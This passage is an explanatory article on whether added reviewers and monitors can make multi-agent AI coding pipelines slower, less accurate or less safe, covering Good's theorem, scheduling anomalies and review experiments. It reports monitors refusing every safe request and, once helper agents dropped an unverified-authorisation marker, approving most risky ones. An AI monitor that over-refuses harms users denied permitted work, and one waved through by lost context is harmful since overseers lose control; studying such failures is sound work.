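# Whether added monitors or reviewers can make multi-agent AI pipelines slower, less accurate or less safe

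## Why an extra checker should never hurt, and what that argument assumes

Software teams now give long tasks to AI agents. An agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that works in steps using tools and messages. Several agents that pass work to one another in a fixed or planned order form a pipeline. Agents make mistakes, and later agents often build on those mistakes instead of catching them, so teams commonly add another agent to check the work. This seems safe because if the checker turns out to be useless, the rest of the pipeline can ignore it and carry on as before.

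A proof supports that reasoning, but real pipelines can break its premises. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains that agents that are each safe alone do not necessarily make a safe system, because their interactions can produce failures that no single agent has. This also applies when one of the agents is there only to prevent failures.

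### A coding pipeline with two checkers

Suppose an online shop wants to offer discount codes. A planner agent splits the job into two parts, storing the codes in the database and adding a box for them to the checkout page. Two worker agents each write one part. A reviewer reads every patch (a proposed change to the code) and returns a critique or a corrected version. A monitor watches the workers' commands and can stop one before it runs, such as a command that would wipe the live customer table. The reviewer and the monitor are both checkers. A checker can also be a human inspector or an ordinary program such as a test suite.

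Companies run pipelines much like this one. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, set hundreds of agents to build a web browser in about a week. The pipeline had planners, workers and a judge agent that decided after each cycle whether to continue. In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described a planner, a generator and an evaluator that together wrote whole applications over several hours.

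Some checkers only advise, some can block work, and others rewrite it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), the reviewer only advises. It accepts or rejects a solution to a mathematics problem and writes a critique, and the worker then gets one chance to revise but may return the same answer. Anthropic's evaluator could block work. It scored each chunk on several criteria, and if any score fell below its threshold, the chunk failed and was sent back. Cursor had an agent that rewrote work. When two workers changed the same file in conflicting ways, a third agent merged the changes for both, according to Lin's later post, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026).

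A worker can ignore a checker's advice, but only whoever sets the pipeline's rules can ignore a block or a rewrite. They could, for example, log the monitor's alarms without acting on them, or discard the reviewer's version and keep the worker's.

### What can get worse

Speed can be measured by latency, the time from the start of one task to its finish, or by throughput, the number of tasks finished per unit of time. Suppose each of the two workers needs 30 minutes per patch, so together they produce four patches an hour. A reviewer that needs 10 minutes per patch raises latency to at least 40 minutes but doesn't change throughput, because it can review six patches an hour. If it needs 20 minutes, it can review only three, so throughput drops to three patches an hour.

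The other outcomes concern quality. Accuracy is the share of tasks with a correct result. Harm let through consists of misses, which are faulty work and harmful actions that no checker objects to. Acceptable work blocked is the damage from false alarms, which are objections to work or actions that were fine.

One of these can improve while another gets worse. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested monitors that had to approve or refuse 40 risky and 16 safe requests. Each monitor read a note that claimed authorisation and a marker showing that nobody had verified the claim. While the marker was in view, the monitors approved almost no risky requests, but they refused many safe ones, and one model refused them all. The experimenters then put two small agents in front of the monitor, one to summarise the note and one to compress it for memory, and these often dropped the marker. Refusals of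 safe requests fell to zero, which would look like an improvement if only false alarms were counted, but approvals of risky requests rose to between 57% and 81%, depending on the monitor.

### The argument that extra information cannot hurt

Decision theorists know the argument as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it back to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

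The proof is short. Without a checker, the pipeline takes the action with the highest expected value; write a₀ for the action and V₀ for its value. With a checker, the pipeline sees a verdict y first and then takes the best action in the light of it. Whatever the verdict, a₀ is still available, so the best action given y is worth at least as much as a₀ given y. Averaging over all possible verdicts gives the value with a checker, V₁:

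V₁ = E[ max over a of E(value of a | y) ] ≥ E[ E(value of a₀ | y) ] = V₀

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) also proves the result by keeping the old action available, this time for an agent that acts over many steps. The mathematician David Blackwell proved a more general version in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as an equivalence between three statements about two sources of information: the first is a noisy copy of the second; every strategy available with the first is also available with the second; and every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever the stakes, expects to do at least as well with the second. The statement about strategies is the formal version of "you can always ignore it". A pipeline without a checker is the case where the first source is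 pure noise.

Suppose that of every 100 patches the two workers write, 80 are correct and 20 are faulty. Merging a correct patch earns 1 point, merging a faulty one loses 2, and discarding a patch scores 0. With no reviewer, the best policy is to merge everything, which scores 80 − 40 = 40 points. A good reviewer objects to 14 of the faulty patches and 8 of the correct ones. Discarding those leaves 72 correct and 6 faulty patches, which score 72 − 12 = 60. A poor reviewer objects to 10 of the faulty patches and 28 of the correct ones. Discarding those leaves 52 − 20 = 32 points, fewer than with no reviewer. But the 38 patches it objected to are worth 28 − 20 = 8 points, so the best policy is to overrule the reviewer and merge them anyway, which keeps the score at 40.

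The good reviewer raises the total by 20 points, and the poor one doesn't lower it. The guarantee applies only to the average total, so individual outcomes can still get worse. Even the good reviewer blocks 8 acceptable patches that would otherwise have gone through.

### Four premises

To carry the argument over from a lone decision-maker to a pipeline, four things have to be true:

1. The pipeline's rules make the best use of what it has, the checker's verdicts included.
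2. The checker uses no time, money or attention that the rest of the pipeline needs.
3. The other agents behave as they did before.
4. The checker has no power to do harm itself.

Under premises 2, 3 and 4, adding a checker changes only the information available to the pipeline. The same workers write the same patches at the same speed, and every earlier course of action is still available. Under premise 1, the pipeline picks the best available course, so on average it cannot do worse than before. If an added checker lowers the expected result, then, at least one premise must be false. But a premise can also be false when the checker is useful. For example, a reviewer that costs money breaks premise 2 and may still be well worth having.

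The theorem has critics even when it is applied to a single person. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion clearly false and looks for the problem in the proof's presuppositions. Models of agent pipelines also need presuppositions. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of where to spend effort on checks, explicitly excludes agents that share a model, signals that an adversary or the system itself can influence, and checks that change what happens later. The last two exclusions are close to premises 3 and 4.

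Premise 1 fails more easily than it may seem. The poor reviewer's objections do carry information, because 26% of the patches it objects to are faulty, against 16% of those it passes. At these stakes, though, discarding a patch improves the score only when the chance of a fault exceeds one in three. A pipeline with a fixed rule to discard anything above 25% would throw away all 38 patches the reviewer objects to and fall from 40 points to 32, despite having more information than before. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) gives the general condition. Under a fixed rule, better information can hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss, drawn as a curve over degrees of belief, is not concave, meaning that the curve somewhere dips below a straight line joining two of its points. The 25% rule produces such a dip because expected loss jumps at the cut-off. Three sections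 test this premise: *How an added check or worker can lengthen a schedule*, where a simple rule for assigning jobs can make the work finish later when help is added; *When a reviewer's objections break correct work*; and *How several monitors combine their verdicts*.

Premise 2 is the one that engineers complain about. Cursor gave one agent the role of "integrator", to control quality and settle conflicts, but found that it created more bottlenecks than it solved. Lin writes that the workers could already handle conflicts themselves, but gives no measurements. In an earlier design, agents had to wait for a lock on a shared task file, which cut the throughput of twenty agents to that of two or three. *Review queues, delays and skipped checks* and *The cost of coordinating more agents on a fixed budget* discuss this premise.

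The clearest counterexample to premise 3 comes from economics. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two firms that make the same good. Say the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If both choose at once, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now let the second firm see the first firm's choice before it moves. The first firm, knowing this, makes 6. The second firm's best reply is 3, which brings the price down to 3 and earns it 9, less than it earned without the information. Ignoring what it saw would not help, because making 4 units would now earn it only 8. Blackwell's guarantee holds for a decision-maker facing nature, which does not change its behavior when observed. Workers who know that a reviewer will read their patches may well change theirs, for instance by testing less. *Braess's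 paradox and agents that choose their own route* and *How checkers come to rely on one another* cover such reactions.

A reviewer that can rewrite a correct patch can introduce a bug, and a monitor that can stop commands can wrongly stop one halfway through a database update. In both cases premise 4 fails, which is the subject of *Checkers as a source of new failures*. *How to test and place a checker* then turns all four premises into practical tests.

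### Cost on top, or a fixed budget

Experiments on checkers answer two questions that readers often confuse. The first is whether a checker helps when its cost is added to what the pipeline already spends. The second is whether it helps when total spending stays the same, so that the workers lose every token (the word fragment in which providers measure and bill model use) that the reviewer uses. Experiments that add the cost on top assume premise 2, at least as far as money goes, while those with a fixed budget test it.

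Tanveer's experiment also measured how many tokens review added. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad problems, and different reviewers then judged the same solutions. Without review, 52 answers were right. A reviewer from another model family raised that to 64 without turning any right answers wrong, but tokens per problem rose from 668 to 3,511. Five unreviewed attempts at each problem would have used about as many tokens, but the experiment didn't test how well five attempts and a vote would do. A much weaker reviewer doubled the tokens without changing any answers.

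Using more tokens does not guarantee even a small gain in accuracy. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten benchmarks, without a cap on total tokens. Five of the six were less accurate than the single agent. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss the answer, had the worst trade-off between tokens and accuracy. It used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent and scored 74.9% against 76.7%. In one ChatEval run on school mathematics, 36 of 371 usable first answers went from right to wrong by the end, and 6 went from wrong to right. EvoAgent, the only workflow that beat the single agent, scored 79.7% with about a quarter more tokens. All these results are from GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

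In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) held the budget fixed by giving a team and a lone agent the same total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member got fewer rounds than the lone agent. The teams' results depended heavily on the task, ranging from 80.8% better than the lone agent's to 70.0% worse.

Extra checking can help even within a fixed budget. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), recent models graded proofs either directly or using summaries that agents had prepared, and preparing the summaries used part of the grading budget. With the summaries, agreement with human verdicts rose from 54.2% to 63.3% for solutions in code but did not improve for proofs in ordinary language. On code, overly lenient verdicts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, but overly strict ones rose from 8.3% to 10.9% (calculated by subtraction).

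Which model does the checking seems to matter more than how many agents take part. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) added a verifier that audits the plan before another agent carries it out. Teams of three copies of one model cost three calls but were only as accurate as a single call. On questions about company finances, using a different model as the verifier raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%, and each task cost five or six cents either way. The study found that a verifier is worth its overhead only if it could have planned better than the planner.

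Supporters of more checking reply that review is cheap. Lin reports that at Cursor it costs much less than the work it audits, and that reviewers with different information or underlying models catch different errors, so their benefits add up. Lin suspects this contributed a good deal to the quality of the code, but gives no comparison without the reviewers. The Anthropic engineer's account is more mixed. The full pipeline cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable game, while the single agent's game did not respond to input. Both the planner and the evaluator contributed to that result. After a move to a stronger model, the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the generator already did reliably, but it still helped on the harder parts of the build. A checker can therefore stop being worth its cost when the workers are upgraded, even if the checker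 itself hasn't changed.

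## How an added check or worker can lengthen a schedule

A pipeline with several agents needs a rule for who does what next. The most natural rule breaks premise 1 because it doesn't always make the best use of the agents. Under this rule, adding a one-minute check can delay the finish of the whole set of jobs by four minutes. The jobs can also finish later after someone adds an agent, shortens every job or removes a dependency between jobs.

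### The list rule

Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied a set of jobs shared among identical processors. Each job has a known length, runs without interruption, and may have to wait for certain other jobs to finish. List scheduling puts all the jobs on one list in order of priority. Whenever a processor is free, it takes the first job on the list that is ready, meaning that the job hasn't been started and everything it waits for has finished. If no job is ready, the processor stays idle until another processor finishes a job, then checks the list again. The makespan is the time from the start until the last job ends.

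In an agent pipeline, the processors are agents, and the list may simply be the order in which the planner wrote down the tasks. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes a design that starts each step as soon as the steps it depends on have finished. If more steps are ready than there are free agents, such a design also needs a priority order, and if that order is fixed, the result is list scheduling.

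### Nine jobs and three improvements that backfire

Graham credits the discovery of the anomalies to a 1960 report by P. Richards. The usual teaching example, which appears in both Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* and Hsu's *Scheduling Anomalies* (2011), has nine jobs, listed in numerical order. If the lengths are in minutes, jobs 1 to 9 take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 minutes. Job 9 can't start until job 1 is finished, and jobs 5 to 8 can't start until job 4 is finished.

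The table shows the timetable for three processors, then the timetable after each of three apparent improvements. Each entry gives a job number, with its start and end times in brackets.

| | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 | Processor 4 | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 (0–3), 9 (3–12) | 2 (0–2), 4 (2–4), 5 (4–8), 7 (8–12) | 3 (0–2), idle (2–4), 6 (4–8), 8 (8–12) | none | 12 |
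| A fourth processor | 1 (0–3), 8 (3–7) | 2 (0–2), 5 (2–6), 9 (6–15) | 3 (0–2), 6 (2–6) | 4 (0–2), 7 (2–6) | 15 |
| Every job one minute shorter | 1 (0–2), 5 (2–5), 8 (5–8) | 2 (0–1), 4 (1–2), 6 (2–5), 9 (5–13) | 3 (0–1), idle (1–2), 7 (2–5) | none | 13 |
| Jobs 5 to 8 no longer wait | 1 (0–3), 6 (3–7), 9 (7–16) | 2 (0–2), 4 (2–4), 7 (4–8) | 3 (0–2), 5 (2–6), 8 (6–10) | none | 16 |

In every case, the makespan depends on when the long job 9 starts. In the original run, it happens to start at minute 3, because job 1 has just finished and jobs 5 to 8, which are higher on the list, are still waiting for job 4. With a fourth processor, job 4 starts at once and ends at minute 2. Three processors then take jobs 5, 6 and 7, processor 1 takes job 8 a minute later, and job 9 has to wait until minute 6. When every job is shorter, jobs 1 and 4 end at the same moment, and the four-minute jobs (now three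 minutes long) again go first. When jobs 5 to 8 no longer wait for anything, all four start before job 9.

Moving job 9 to the top of the list avoids all of these delays. The makespan is then 12 with the fourth processor, 10 with the shorter jobs and 12 with the dependencies removed. No schedule can be shorter, because job 1 followed by job 9 takes that long on any number of processors. The processors follow the rule they were given in every run, whereas the delay in Braess's paradox comes from agents that choose their own route.

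### A one-minute check that costs four minutes

Here is a constructed example with a check, for illustration only. Two agents work on the online shop, and either can do any job. The list reads:

- A, a change to the customer database (2 minutes)
- B, a new page template (3 minutes)
- S1 and S2, two small pages that need the template (3 minutes each)
- L, the new checkout, which needs the database change (8 minutes)

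Now someone adds M, a one-minute check of the database change, to the list just ahead of S1. L cannot start until M finishes.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | A (0–2), L (2–10) | B (0–3), S1 (3–6), S2 (6–9) | 10 |
| Check, list rule | A (0–2), M (2–3), S1 (3–6), L (6–14) | B (0–3), S2 (3–6) | 14 |
| Check, best schedule | A (0–2), M (2–3), L (3–11) | B (0–3), S1 (3–6), S2 (6–9) | 11 |

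The check itself adds one of the four extra minutes. The list rule adds the other three, because the check and the template finish at the same time, and by then the two small pages are ready and come before the checkout on the list.

The length of the check is a poor guide to the delay. If M took 54 seconds, agent 1 would be free just before the template was done, when only L was ready, and would finish L at 10.9 minutes. If M took one minute, the makespan would jump to 14 minutes, and it would stay there for any check of up to four minutes. A team that estimated the new makespan by adding the reviewer's time to the old one would be badly wrong over most of that range.

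If L may start without waiting for M but the two agents still have to do the check, the makespan is still 14, because M is higher on the list and agent 1 still takes it at minute 2. Adding a separate reviewer who does only M does not help either as long as L waits for the verdict. The check then takes no working time from either agent, but agent 1 sits idle for a minute and then takes a small page as before. The three avoidable minutes come from the order of the list, so this is a failure of premise 1, separate from the queues that form at a busy reviewer. Moving L ahead of S1 on the list reduces the makespan to 11, as does adding a third agent able to do any job.

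### How much worse it can get

Graham proved a limit on the damage. Let W be the old makespan on m processors and W′ the new one on m′ processors. Between the two runs anyone may reorder the list, shorten jobs, remove dependencies and change the number of processors, all at once. Then

W′ / W ≤ 1 + (m − 1) / m′

The proof bounds the total idle time in the new run by building a chain of jobs backward from the one that finishes last. At the latest moment before that job started when some processor was idle, something the job depends on must still have been running, because otherwise the idle processor would have taken the job. The proof adds that earlier job to the chain and repeats the step from there until no earlier idle time remains. Each job in the chain depends on the one before, and whenever any processor is idle, another is running a job from the chain. If the chain takes C minutes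 in total, then at most m′ − 1 processors are idle for at most C minutes, so the total idle time is at most (m′ − 1)C.

The new run uses m′W′ processor-minutes, split between work and idle time. The work is at most mW, because the old run completed at least as much work in W minutes on m processors. The chain takes at most W minutes, because the old run also had to do those jobs one after another and none of them was shorter then, so the idle time is at most (m′ − 1)W. Therefore m′W′ ≤ mW + (m′ − 1)W, and dividing by m′W gives the bound.

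For the nine jobs, going from three processors to four could lengthen the schedule by at most 50%, and the actual increase is 25%. Removing the dependencies lengthens it by 33%, where the bound allows 67%. Going from three processors to twenty can lengthen the work by at most 10%. If the work starts with a single agent, m − 1 is zero, so extra agents can never make it finish later. That last result assumes that passing work between agents takes no time. Selvakumar (1993) showed in *A list scheduling anomaly* that list rules produce a further anomaly when messages between jobs take a noticeable time, as they usually do between agents.

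The theorem as stated does not cover an inserted check, because the check adds both work and a dependency. But all the proof needs from the old run is that it completed the same jobs in W minutes, so the best possible schedule for those jobs, including the check, can take the place of the old run. With m agents in both runs, the list rule therefore takes at most 2 − 1/m times as long as the best schedule. This limit is 1.5 for two agents. The actual ratio in the constructed example is 14/11, or about 1.27.

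Graham also showed that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound. One of his constructions, shown here with ten processors, starts with ten opening jobs that each last only a moment. Ten one-minute jobs must wait for all the opening jobs. Nine nine-minute jobs can start at any time, and a tenth nine-minute job must wait for all the one-minute jobs. If the list puts the opening jobs first and the nine-minute jobs last, the work ends after about 10 minutes. But if nine of the opening jobs are made slightly shorter, nine processors come free a moment early and take the nine-minute jobs, because nothing else is ready. The tenth processor has to run the one-minute jobs one after another, so the last nine-minute job cannot start until minute 10, and the work ends after about 19 minutes. Every possible list gives the same result, because the nine processors have no other jobs to take when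 they come free. Having them wait a moment would help, but the rule forbids it.

Such extreme cases may be rare. Graham had evidence only from early computer simulations, in which schedules at least 10% longer than the best were "quite common".

### Why not just use the best schedule?

Someone who favours more checking could fairly blame the three anomalies on a crude scheduling rule, since none of them can occur under the best schedule. A scheduler can leave an extra agent idle, keep following a dependency that has been removed, or pause after a job that ends early until its old finishing time. The earlier "you can always ignore it" argument is therefore valid here.

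The objection also holds, with a small correction, for an inserted check. We can start with the best schedule without the check, run the check straight after the job it inspects, and delay everything that would have started after that job by the length of the check. The new schedule still respects every dependency, so a one-minute check lengthens the best schedule by at most one minute.

Finding the best schedule can be hard. Harvey Mudd College's slides describe the problem as NP-hard for all but the most trivial cases, which means that with every known method, the worst-case computing time grows explosively as jobs are added. This is a serious obstacle with hundreds of agents, but a computer can schedule nine jobs by trying every possible schedule. Even in a small pipeline, though, the best schedule depends on how long each job will take, and with agents nobody knows this beforehand. In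 *Scepsy*, Wagenländer, White and colleagues recorded a workflow in which one language model proposes steps of reasoning and a second model, a checker, scores them. Depending on the request, the first model ran between 24 and 844 times, and the answer took between 9 and 264 seconds.

Some jobs, such as repairs prompted by a reviewer's objection, cannot be predicted with certainty when the schedule is drawn up. Hsu remarks that if jobs become known only when their predecessors finish, the only practical option may be a greedy rule, which always starts whatever job is ready.

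Albers (2012), in *Ronald Graham*, reviews scheduling in which independent jobs arrive one at a time and each must be assigned to a machine immediately and permanently. Suppose three agents receive six one-hour jobs and then a three-hour job. The list rule spreads the small jobs evenly and finishes after five hours, while a planner who knew about the long job could keep an agent free for it and finish after three. With m machines, the list rule never takes more than 2 − 1/m times as long as the best schedule, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.88 for every number of machines. Knowing about the jobs in advance helps far more than using a better rule. Graham showed in a 1969 paper that if the lengths are known and the longest jobs go first, the schedule takes at most 4/3 − 1/(3m) times as long as the best one, or about 1.22 times for three agents. That result applies only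 to independent jobs. When jobs depend on one another, giving priority to the job at the head of the longest remaining chain can still take nearly twice as long as necessary if there are many machines.

These are worst cases, and a sensible order of priority often does much better. In *A comparison of list schedules for parallel processing systems*, Adam, Chandy and Dickson (1974) found large differences between the list rules then in use, and one rule came close to the best schedule. They also studied jobs of random length. Newer systems try to predict run times instead. *Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent LLM Workflows on Heterogeneous GPUs* (2026) describes a scheduler that estimates how long each model call will take, commits only the next part of the plan and revises the rest as calls finish. Wagenländer and colleagues found that each model's share of the total running time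 varied up to four times less than the time itself. These shares are steady enough for deciding how much hardware each model should get, but they help little in deciding which of two waiting jobs should go first, and the anomalies depend on that order.

### Agents that are never idle and still fall behind

The examples so far have had a fixed set of jobs, but many services receive a steady stream of requests, and the pipeline has to keep up. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (Li, Dai and Peng, 2025) analyses work-conserving rules, which always run a machine at full capacity when enough work is waiting for it. It proves that a large class of these rules reaches the highest possible throughput on a single engine (a program that runs one language model). In an experiment at 14.3 requests a second, two widely used serving programs that sometimes ran below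 capacity fell further and further behind, while a work-conserving one kept up.

Scheduling can go wrong with only two agents. Li and colleagues imagine a shop where agent 1 looks up products and policies and agent 2 handles tone and compliance, which makes it partly a checker. Product searches go from agent 1 to agent 2, and complaints go the other way. Each request has a short first stage, averaging 64 tokens, and a long second stage, averaging 544. Each agent can process 768 tokens per step, and requests arrive at 90% of the rate the system should be able to handle. In the simulation, the backlog grew without limit when both agents gave priority to the long second stages, a seemingly reasonable rule because those requests are nearly finished. The backlog stayed bounded when they gave priority to the short first stages instead, and Li and colleagues state that this can be proved.

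This happens because the agents end up taking turns. While agent 1 works through a backlog of complaints, it starts no product searches, so agent 2 receives no long jobs and soon has little to do. Once the complaints are finished, agent 1 quickly passes on all the waiting product searches. While agent 2 works through those, new complaints wait and agent 1 runs short of work. The long stages alone need about 80% of each agent's capacity (calculated from the token counts), so the agents cannot keep up when usually only one of them is working on a long stage. Each agent still follows the rule, because it is idle only when the work it could do is waiting at the other agent.

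Two workers who review each other's patches form the same kind of loop. They would have the same problem only if reviews took priority over writing and filled more than half of each worker's capacity, which is unusual when a review is quicker than the work it inspects. Li and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that work-conserving rules reach full throughput in a layout closer to an ordinary pipeline, where one agent splits a request between two others and a fourth combines the results. The job sizes in the two-agent example are assumptions chosen to show the effect, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

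### Evidence from real pipelines

No one seems to have published a measurement of Graham's anomalies in a deployed agent pipeline. Measuring them would require running the same jobs with and without an extra agent or check, recording when each job started and ended, and separating the effect of job order from the large random variation in run times.

The closest evidence comes from *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026), which measured the makespan of agent workflows on seven benchmarks. Some workflows ran in rounds, and each round had to wait for the slowest agent in the previous one. A method that shortened the longest chain of dependent steps reduced the makespan without lowering average accuracy in any reported comparison. This supports the usual concern that a check placed on the longest chain delays everything after it. The paper didn't test whether a list rule adds further delay, as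 one did in the constructed example.

Many current systems are also too simple to show the anomalies. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 run a loop with at most one step active at a time. In such a loop, a one-minute check adds one minute to the schedule, whatever order the jobs are listed in. The anomalies become possible when developers let several agents work at once. The order in which free agents pick up jobs then deserves as much attention as the number of agents.

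## When a reviewer's objections break correct work

A reviewer's objections can change the content of the work, whereas a badly ordered schedule only delays it. When a reviewer objects to a patch, the worker usually revises it, and the revision may fix a fault or introduce one. Whether review raises accuracy depends on how often each happens, which depends on the worker as much as on the reviewer.

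### Repairs minus damage

Suppose a worker gets a share a of its tasks right before review. Four more numbers describe one round of review:

- r, the recall, is the share of wrong work to which the reviewer objects.
- c is the chance that an objection to wrong work leads to a repair.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of correct work to which the reviewer objects.
- d is the chance that a false alarm leads to damage, meaning that the revision turns correct work into wrong work.

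Wrong work makes up 1 − a of the total. The reviewer objects to a share r of it, and a share c of those objections lead to a repair, so repairs add (1 − a)·r·c to the accuracy. By the same reasoning, damage takes away a·f·d. Nothing else affects accuracy. A fault that the reviewer misses stays a fault, an objection that the worker ignores changes nothing, and a revision that replaces one wrong answer with another is still wrong. So

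change in accuracy = (1 − a)·r·c − a·f·d

The good reviewer from the online shop objects to 70% of faulty patches and 10% of correct ones. Suppose the pipeline now sends flagged patches back for revision instead of discarding them, and revision fixes half of the flagged faulty patches but breaks half of the flagged correct ones. The shop's workers get 80 of every 100 patches right. The reviewer objects to 14 of the 20 faulty patches, which leads to 7 repairs, and to 8 of the 80 correct ones, which leads to 4 new faults. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83%.

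If the same reviewer checks a worker that gets 95 of 100 patches right, it repairs an average of 1.75 of the 5 faulty patches but breaks 4.75 of the 95 correct ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92% because the reviewer, though no worse than before, has fewer faulty patches to repair and more correct ones it can break.

The two effects cancel when the worker's accuracy is r·c / (r·c + f·d), which is 87.5% for this reviewer. Review raises accuracy for workers below that point and lowers it for workers above it. As workers improve, review has to break correct work much less often to be useful. If a worker gets 99% of its tasks right and review fixes half of the rest, accuracy rises only if review breaks fewer than about 1 in 200 correct results.

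Designers who knew these rates could have the pipeline stop consulting the reviewer once the worker passed the break-even point, without any loss. The loss comes from a fixed rule that every objection triggers a revision, which always replaces the original. That rule makes poor use of the reviewer's verdicts, so premise 1 fails.

The formula also counts all errors equally, so a reviewer that fixes security holes but breaks page layouts can lower accuracy while making the shop safer.

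### Claude and Codex review each other's code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of two coding models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, as writer and reviewer. The models solved 116 medium and hard problems from programming contests, and hidden tests checked whether each program was correct. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a revised version, which always replaced the draft.

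The reviewer rewrote the work directly, so the experiment shows only the products r·c (the share of wrong drafts repaired) and f·d (the share of correct drafts broken). The percentages in brackets and the break-even points in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Pass rate after | Break-even accuracy |
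|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 89.7% | 93% |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 84.5% | 90% |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% | 91% |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 82.8% | 71% |

Both gains for Codex's drafts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The loss for Claude's drafts did too, but only narrowly.

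The formula helps explain why Codex's reviews improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. If Codex had repaired and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, accuracy would have fallen by about 1 point, because Claude left so few wrong drafts to repair. Claude's higher starting accuracy therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the 12.9-point gain on Codex's drafts and the 8.6-point loss on Claude's. The rest arose because Codex repaired a smaller share of the wrong drafts and broke a larger share of the correct ones when reviewing Claude's work.

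Claude and Codex each repaired 3 of Claude's 10 failures, so they differed only in how much correct work they broke. But with so few failures, the repair rates are very uncertain.

In one of the 13 broken cases, Codex replaced a working method based on a sorted list with one based on a heap (another way of keeping data in order), and the new version failed the hidden tests. After reading a few cases by hand, Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude tends to make small local repairs. The evidence for this is thin, because they did not count rewrites, and the one repair they cite as typical of Claude appears in their own table as Codex reviewing itself. At least one of the 26 repairs did not involve the program's logic. Claude removed formatting marks that had prevented the test software from reading Codex's answer, which a simple format check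 could have done with almost no computation.

Review made tasks slower and more expensive. Codex alone cost $0.19 per task and took 38.5 seconds, while Codex with Claude as reviewer cost $0.44 and took 112.4 seconds. Codex reviewing itself cost $0.31 and took 67.9 seconds. Per additional task solved, Claude's review cost about $1.40 and Codex's self-review about $0.95. The harmful pairing cost $0.38 and took 118 seconds, compared with $0.23 and 86.2 seconds for Claude alone.

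Claude alone was more accurate, cheaper and faster than Codex with Claude as its reviewer. On these problems, a team that can use either model for either job would do best to have Claude, the stronger writer, work without a reviewer.

LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) quotes Xiang's advice to have someone "more senior" review the work, as with human engineers. In the same article, Suzhen Zhong, who researches code review by agents at Queen's University in Canada, warns that real projects are hard to reproduce in a single benchmark because they differ in complexity and review customs. The contest problems were self-contained, so the experiment didn't test whether a reviewer notices that a patch conflicts with another part of a large program.

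### High recall, little benefit

We can fill in all four rates from Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems, because the reviewer only raised objections and the worker made the revisions. Every reviewer judged the same 100 answers, 52 right and 48 wrong.

| Reviewer | Recall (r) | Objections to wrong answers that led to repair (c) | False alarms (f) | False alarms that led to damage (d) | Accuracy after |
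|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model family (gpt-oss-20b) | 27 of 48 | 12 of 27 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 1 | 64% |
| The worker's own model | 41 of 48 | 9 of 41 | 18 of 52 | 3 of 18 | 58% |
| A weak model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2 of 48 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 52 | none occurred | 52% |

Self-review found 85% of the errors, against 56%, but produced half the gain. It also objected to 35% of the correct answers, and its objections to wrong answers led to a repair only about half as often. Self-review's rise from 52% to 58% is small enough to be chance, whereas the rise to 64% is not. The weak reviewer approved almost everything, so it could do little to help or harm.

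In one false alarm, the worker had correctly answered 17 to a problem about counting circles. The same model, acting as the reviewer, objected that the reasoning was flawed and used a theorem about triangles to argue that the number must be smaller. The worker accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7.

In 15 of the 18 false alarms, however, the worker returned the same correct answer. In the other three, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Tanveer concludes that self-review seemed safe only because the worker tended to keep its answers. If all 18 false alarms had produced wrong answers and the number of repairs had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% without review.

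The same worker changed its answer after 32 of the 41 objections to wrong answers (calculated from the published counts), so it resisted bad objections much more than good ones. This may be because it reached the same answer again when it rechecked problems it could solve, while its wrong answers were less stable. Letting the worker judge objections for itself prevented most of the damage that a rule of strict obedience would have caused.

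Tanveer describes the study as a controlled pilot. It used one worker, one round of revision and only problems with numerical answers. The difference between 64% and 58% is not statistically significant. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have caused some of the false alarms. The measured recall of gpt-oss-20b is probably an underestimate, because a provider's rate limit cut off 16% of its reviews and these counted as approvals.

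### Good advice that changes nothing

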